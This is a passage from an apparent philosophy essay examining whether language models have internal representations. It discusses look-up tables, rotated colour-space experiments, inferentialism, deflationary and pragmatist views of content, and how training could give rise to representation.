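A look-up table lists an output for each input. Yetman treats the idea that language models work this way as the main rival to his own. Any function with finitely many inputs can in principle be written as a table, and a network with billions of weights could store a very large one. If a table could explain everything a model writes, we would have no reason to suppose that the model also has representations.

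Critics sometimes describe language models as haphazardly stitching together sequences of words from their training data. Yetman points out that this may describe only the task of producing likely text, which any mechanism could perform. The description rules out representations only if it means that the model retrieves what it has stored. A system that does nothing else can't handle new cases, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12.

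Besides Othello-GPT, Yetman's main evidence comes from Patel and Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), which also reports the experiments on compass directions. Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange, where the numbers are amounts of red, green and blue. They then asked it to name codes from a different part of the colour range. Yetman reports that the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time.

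The model could have memorised such pairs from its training text, where colour codes are common. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. A memorised pair such as [255, 165, 0] and "orange" would now give a wrong answer, yet the model scored 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored 13%, which Yetman treats as the level of chance. This difference would be hard to explain if the model used no relations among colours. If it does use them, it should also score above chance after other changes that preserve those relations, such as a reflection.

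The scores are low, partly because an answer such as "wine" counted as wrong when the expected name was "dark red". They are evidence of only a rough grasp of how colours relate to one another.

Some critics reply that language models do approximate retrieval. Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. It has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that this kind of retrieval still relies on representations, because the program compares the new word with stored representations of letter pairs. He responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang, who compared language models to blurry compressed images of the web, by arguing that compression may be how representations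 form.

This answer keeps the word "representation" but weakens the claim considerably. "Kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the program would translate it as *chaton* too. Errors like this show that if the program represents anything, it represents spelling. The useful question about approximate retrieval is therefore which similarities the system relies on. A model that grouped "kitty" with "cat" rather than with "kitchen" would be tracking something closer to meaning than to spelling.

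Yetman also denies that success on new cases can prove that a system has representations. In his example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She gets there, although she has never driven to the school from where she is. She may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at each junction out of habit and happened to arrive. Only evidence about what guided her would show which she did, which is why the edits to Othello-GPT's activations matter more than its score. Language models do memorise some text, and Yetman doesn't deny that they sometimes use look-up, but he claims that this doesn't explain everything they do.

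### Meaning as inference

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, accept that a language model's sentences have meaning but explain that meaning without reference to the world. They apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that a sentence's meaning consists in what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. Someone who understands "this is an apple" can infer that it is a fruit, and "this apple is green" rules out "this apple is red". Language models learn such connections from text, without any logical rules from their designers.

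Inferentialists explain reference as a relation between expressions. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the word "it" takes its meaning from "that pig". Arai and Tsugawa found that BERT's attention connects "it" strongly to both "that" and "pig", and they suggest that this is how a model resolves reference without contact with the things its words refer to.

One argument against representation is that the people who supply a model's training text and feedback can change at will what it accepts, so nothing guarantees a representational relation between the model and the world. For example, if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably accept the new sentence. But this example seems to support the opposite conclusion. The new sentence is false because of what apples are like, so it must be about apples.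 Children who learned from a dishonest textbook would also end up with false beliefs, and we wouldn't conclude that their beliefs represented nothing.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for a conversational model, is a matter of agreement between the model and the people who respond to it. But we need to distinguish what is true from what people agree on. If the model said that Sydney was Australia's capital and all its reviewers agreed, the answer would be true under this proposal, and we couldn't explain why a traveller who relied on it failed to find the parliament.

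Inferentialism is a better theory of what sentences mean than of how a network produces them. Something inside the model has to connect "apple" with "fruit", and an inferentialist can accept that an internal state representing apples is part of how it does so. Arai and Tsugawa themselves list difficulties in applying Brandom's theory to networks. For example, the theory is about whole propositions, whereas networks compute with continuous vectors, and on this theory only rational beings who can give reasons have concepts.

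### Content as a gloss

As Richmond describes Frances Egan's view, a scientific theory of the brain characterises its activity without mentioning representation. Scientists can still talk about what the activity represents, but this is a "gloss" that helps them communicate and connect the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. For the number unit, the theory would be that the probability of "are" is 1/(1 + e^(−2.2u)), where u is the unit's value, and the gloss would be that u represents the subject's number.

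This view makes the disjunction problem much easier. If we want to explain how the network matches verbs to subjects, we can say that the unit represents plurals and misrepresents "news". If we want to explain what activates the unit, we can say that it represents a final "s" and represents "news" correctly. We don't have to choose between these descriptions. The gloss is still needed, because the equation doesn't mention subjects or verbs. Without the gloss, we could calculate everything the unit does and still not explain why a network containing it is good at grammar.

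On Rosa Cao's pragmatist view, whether a state counts as a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. But a scientist can't make something a representation just by calling it one. Cao requires, in a passage Yetman quotes, that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Someone who stopped using the word "representation" but kept this requirement would lose very little, since they could still predict how the network will respond to an intervention.

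Richmond reports a persistent objection to such deflationary views, versions of which Ramsey, Hutto, Myin and other philosophers have pressed. According to the objection, if being a representation is only a matter of convenience, the deflationist agrees with those who say there are no representations. If it is more than that, the deflationist holds the ordinary view with an unusual definition.

### What the word lets scientists do

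Richmond tries to avoid the objection by explaining what scientists can do with the notion of representation, without saying what representation is. He argues that the notion lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach will probably describe its voltages as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, because logic then provides hypotheses about how the parts affect one another. Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of gears, describe one of its parts in terms of the moon's uneven motion and test that description against how the part moves.

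According to Richmond, neuroscientists do the same when they say that a brain area represents faces. They use a relation in the world, between an object's visible features and whether it is a face, as a model of what the brain area does. Calling a response a misrepresentation means that it departs from the model, as a mineralogist might call a crystal imperfect. Some departures are worth studying, such as the tendency to see faces in electrical outlets, and scientists can ignore others.

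The facts still limit what scientists can say. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with the mouse's location and with the direction it is about to turn, but the correlation with turning exists only because mice drift to one side as they prepare to turn. Richmond concludes that scientists should model the hippocampus as representing location. The same reasoning applies to truth probes. If "true" and "follows the instruction" both describe a direction in a model's activations, researchers should prefer the description that still fits when a statement is true but doesn't follow the instruction, or the reverse.

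Richmond argues that we don't need a definition of representation to use it in explanations, just as an ecologist doesn't need a definition of "tree" to explain that fish declined because a region lost its trees. This is persuasive about scientific practice. But Richmond accepts that his account would not work as a definition, because almost any system can be modelled on many others, and everyone's hippocampus would then represent everyone else's. He therefore leaves open whether a network that nobody has modelled represents anything. A scientist can do without an answer, but whether a chatbot has a false belief or only produces a false sentence is a question about the chatbot, not about the best way to study it.

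If scientists stopped using the vocabulary of representation, they could still test any description of how a network's parts affect one another, but they would have far less idea which of the enormous number of possible descriptions to try.

### Whether explaining representation presupposes it

Wu argues that philosophers can't yet explain how representation first arises. He is concerned with states that are about something, that affect later processing because of what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. He examines five frameworks, including teleosemantics, and finds that each assumes at some point that the system already has such states. Natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but teleosemantics applies only to states that other parts of the organism already use as guides. Wu thinks any explanation of how those parts came to use them will assume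 some earlier representation, which would need explaining in turn. He therefore requires a theory of the origin of representation to describe the system before it represents anything, without concepts that presuppose representation, and to make the transition to representing intelligible.

Training a network seems to meet the requirement about the starting point. For the number unit, the weight w on its link to the verb starts at 0, so nothing uses the unit. The gradient for w depends on u, as before. If u can vary smoothly, the gradient for u is

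∂L/∂u = (p − y)w.

While w is 0, this is 0 too, as with the unread unit. But if the unit happens to match the verb slightly more often than not, w grows, and training also adjusts the weights leading into the unit so that it matches better. The better it matches, the more w grows. The unit and the part that uses it develop together in small steps, none of which requires either to represent anything already.

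Wu would probably reply that this produces only what he calls a statistical encoding, a state that compresses regularities in the data. He accepts that networks have these, and adds that describing a physical state doesn't explain why it counts as a representation. But if the criteria for representation concern what a state carries information about, what uses it and how its effects fit its content, then a process that produces a state meeting those criteria has produced a representation. Anyone who thinks something is still missing has to say what it is.

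Wu suggests how to tell the two apart. A system with representations of the demanding kind should keep performing well even where the statistics of its training data don't match the structure of the subject. He cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse in such cases, though developers have released much stronger models since. The rotated colours are such a case, because the new pairings are unlikely to occur in any text, and the model did no worse on them.

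Wu doesn't claim to have shown that language models lack representations. If we didn't use the word until someone explained how representation begins, we couldn't use it for animals either, and we would lose the contrast between Othello-GPT's internal board and a list of memorised games. Wu compares the theories he criticises to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication. That would be a bad explanation of how life began, but its failure would give us no reason to doubt that genes replicate.
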